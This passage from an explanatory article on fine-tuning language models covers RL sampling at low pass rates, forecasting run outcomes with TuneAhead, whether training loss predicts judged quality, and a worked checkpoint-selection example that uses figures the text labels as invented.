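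If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $g$ independent answers is all right or all wrong with probability

$$p^g+(1-p)^g.$$

When the pass rate $p$ is below 0.083, a group of eight samples is more likely than not to contain no correct answer, which makes it useless for reinforcement learning. The most heavily trained checkpoint started with a pass rate of 0.187, at which about 19% of groups would be useless. Its pass rate fell to 0.02 during reinforcement learning, which would raise that share to 85%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started above 0.35 at every checkpoint, and for that model the usual rule of picking the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 did no noticeable harm.

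The damage may be smaller than it looks in the third column. In the fuller test, with 128 answers per problem instead of 20, the first and last checkpoints differed by 4 points, not 32. The last checkpoint's final score in that test was higher than its best score during training, so the two evaluations don't agree well.

Entropy is not a safe target by itself, because spreading probability over arbitrary tokens doesn't give a model more good solutions to try. Aphale and Liu retrained the last checkpoint with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to every other token in the vocabulary. This raised pass@1 to 60%, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21.4%.

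### Forecasting a run from its first 100 steps

All these measurements require at least some SFT to be done first. *TuneAhead* predicts the result of a run from 24 inputs. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the lengths of its examples, the share of near-duplicates and its perplexity under a reference model. The other ten come from a 100-step trial and include how quickly and steadily the loss falls, how large the gradients are and how flat the loss surface is. A set of decision trees fitted to earlier runs predicts the score from these inputs.

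The researchers did more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept 370 for testing. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted MMLU accuracy.

| Basis of the prediction | Error, points |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating held-out loss from the trial | 7.43 |
| Perplexity under the pretrained model | 6.58 |
| 14 dataset inputs | 3.50 |
| 10 trial inputs | 3.38 |
| Speed of the early fall in loss | 3.33 |
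| Scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
| All 24 inputs | 1.47 |

About 95% of the full method's predictions were within 3 points of the true score. How fast the loss fell early on predicted the score as well by itself as all ten trial inputs did together, so most of the method's advantage came from combining the trial with information about the data.

An error of 1.47 points is small for this collection of runs, more than half of which scored below 50%. The forecast was very good at rejecting bad runs: with a target of 55%, it kept 94.5% of the successful runs and almost no unsuccessful ones. It was much worse at identifying the best runs. With a target of 70%, it selected about 33 of the 370 runs, but only 9 of those were among the roughly 11 that scored above 70%. For an engineer choosing between several good recipes, the error could easily be larger than the differences between them.

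The method also needs a separate collection of finished runs for each new base model. The error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs on Qwen2-0.5B. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes the same model hundreds of times, but not someone planning a single project.

### Training loss and judged quality

There is also evidence that training loss alone can be enough to predict performance. *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks* (O'Neill and Kirkby, 2025) studied a clinical scribe, a model that writes medical notes. Because such notes have no single right answer, a language model graded them pass or fail under each of five prompts. The researchers work for Baseten, which fine-tunes and runs open models for customers and would benefit from cheap evaluation.

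One experiment compared 15 configurations, with five sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) each trained on three amounts of data (1,293, 2,586 and 4,673 examples). All used LoRA with the same settings. Final training loss explained 74% of the variation in pass rate, and models with a loss 0.1 lower had pass rates about 18.5 points higher on average. Among models trained on the same amount of data, loss explained 90% to 98% of the variation. The correlation was almost the same with a second, much stricter judge.

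Each of the high figures for a fixed amount of data comes from five models that differ only in size. Larger models usually both fit the data better and write better notes, so the number of parameters might have predicted the ranking just as well. Loss predicted the pass rate less accurately in one comparison within a single model size. With more data, the 14-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 0.238 to 0.265. The overall trend implies a fall of 5 points in its pass rate, but the actual fall was 0.7 points.

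O'Neill and Kirkby say they confirmed the pattern with up to a million examples and models of 235 billion parameters, but they give no figures for those tests. They warn that the pattern depends on carefully tuned judges, and suggest that loss might be used to check the judges. It would then be circular to cite agreement between the judges and loss as evidence for training loss.

In a writing experiment, *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) applied one SFT recipe to six models with different earlier training. Two models tied for the lowest final loss, 0.854, but one wrote substantially better than the other. The model with the highest loss, 0.862, did have the lowest writing score.

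Baseten's larger study, by O'Neill and colleagues, measured held-out loss and found that models began to overfit after about two epochs. Further epochs did not improve judged quality and weakened the models' ability to follow general instructions. Stopping near the lowest held-out loss was sensible for these customer tasks, but for long reasoning it would often have ended training too early.

### Choosing a checkpoint

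Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model for eight passes over 2,000 worked physics solutions, holding out 300 other problems for choosing a checkpoint and 600 for a final test. The following results are invented.

| | 2 passes | 4 passes | 6 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy, training set | 79% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Held-out loss | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Answers finished | 71% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
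| Accuracy, one attempt | 41% | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Pass@16 | 78% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Following instructions | 62% | 61% | 60% | 52% |

1. **Check that training was stable.** A sudden jump in training or held-out loss can rule out a run. In the main learning-rate tests by O'Neill and colleagues, every LoRA run whose held-out loss ended well above its minimum had used the highest learning rate. The gradual rise in this example is not a reason to reject a checkpoint.

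2. **Check whether the model has trained for long enough.** After two passes, 29% of answers are unfinished, so the low accuracy may not reflect the model's reasoning. Scores outside the training subject may also still be in the dip that Ren and colleagues found, so a poor early checkpoint doesn't rule out the recipe. Token accuracy near 100% suggests that more passes will add little, but can't show which late checkpoint is best.

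3. **Compare accuracy on the 300 problems**, with the sampling settings that users will have. This rules out the two-pass checkpoint, which the lowest held-out loss would have selected. The gap between six and eight passes is only three problems, too few to matter. In maths runs, Chang and colleagues found that using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 improved this kind of choice by 0.32 points on new problems. It then beat selection by loss by 0.71 points, but had no clear advantage over simply keeping the last checkpoint (a difference of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35). The last checkpoint is therefore a reasonable default unless another measurement counts against it.

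4. **Look at variety and other abilities.** Here they do count against the last checkpoint. Eight passes gave no better accuracy than six, but pass@16 and instruction-following are clearly lower. If users will see one answer, six passes is a good choice. If reinforcement learning comes next, the engineer should also try the four-pass checkpoint, which has a lower held-out loss and a similar pass@16.

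5. **Test the chosen checkpoint on the 600 unused problems**, together with the base model and the last checkpoint. The 300 problems can't provide a fair final score, because the winner may have been lucky on them. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of a test set, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by only 0.05 on the other.

With 600 problems and an accuracy near 58%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. That is precise enough to show whether fine-tuning was worthwhile, but not to rank two checkpoints that differ by one point.

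The final test should resemble the model's real use as closely as possible, including kinds of requests missing from the training data. If students will ask this model for help with dangerous experiments, the engineer has to test its answers to those requests, which none of the six measurements in the table covers.
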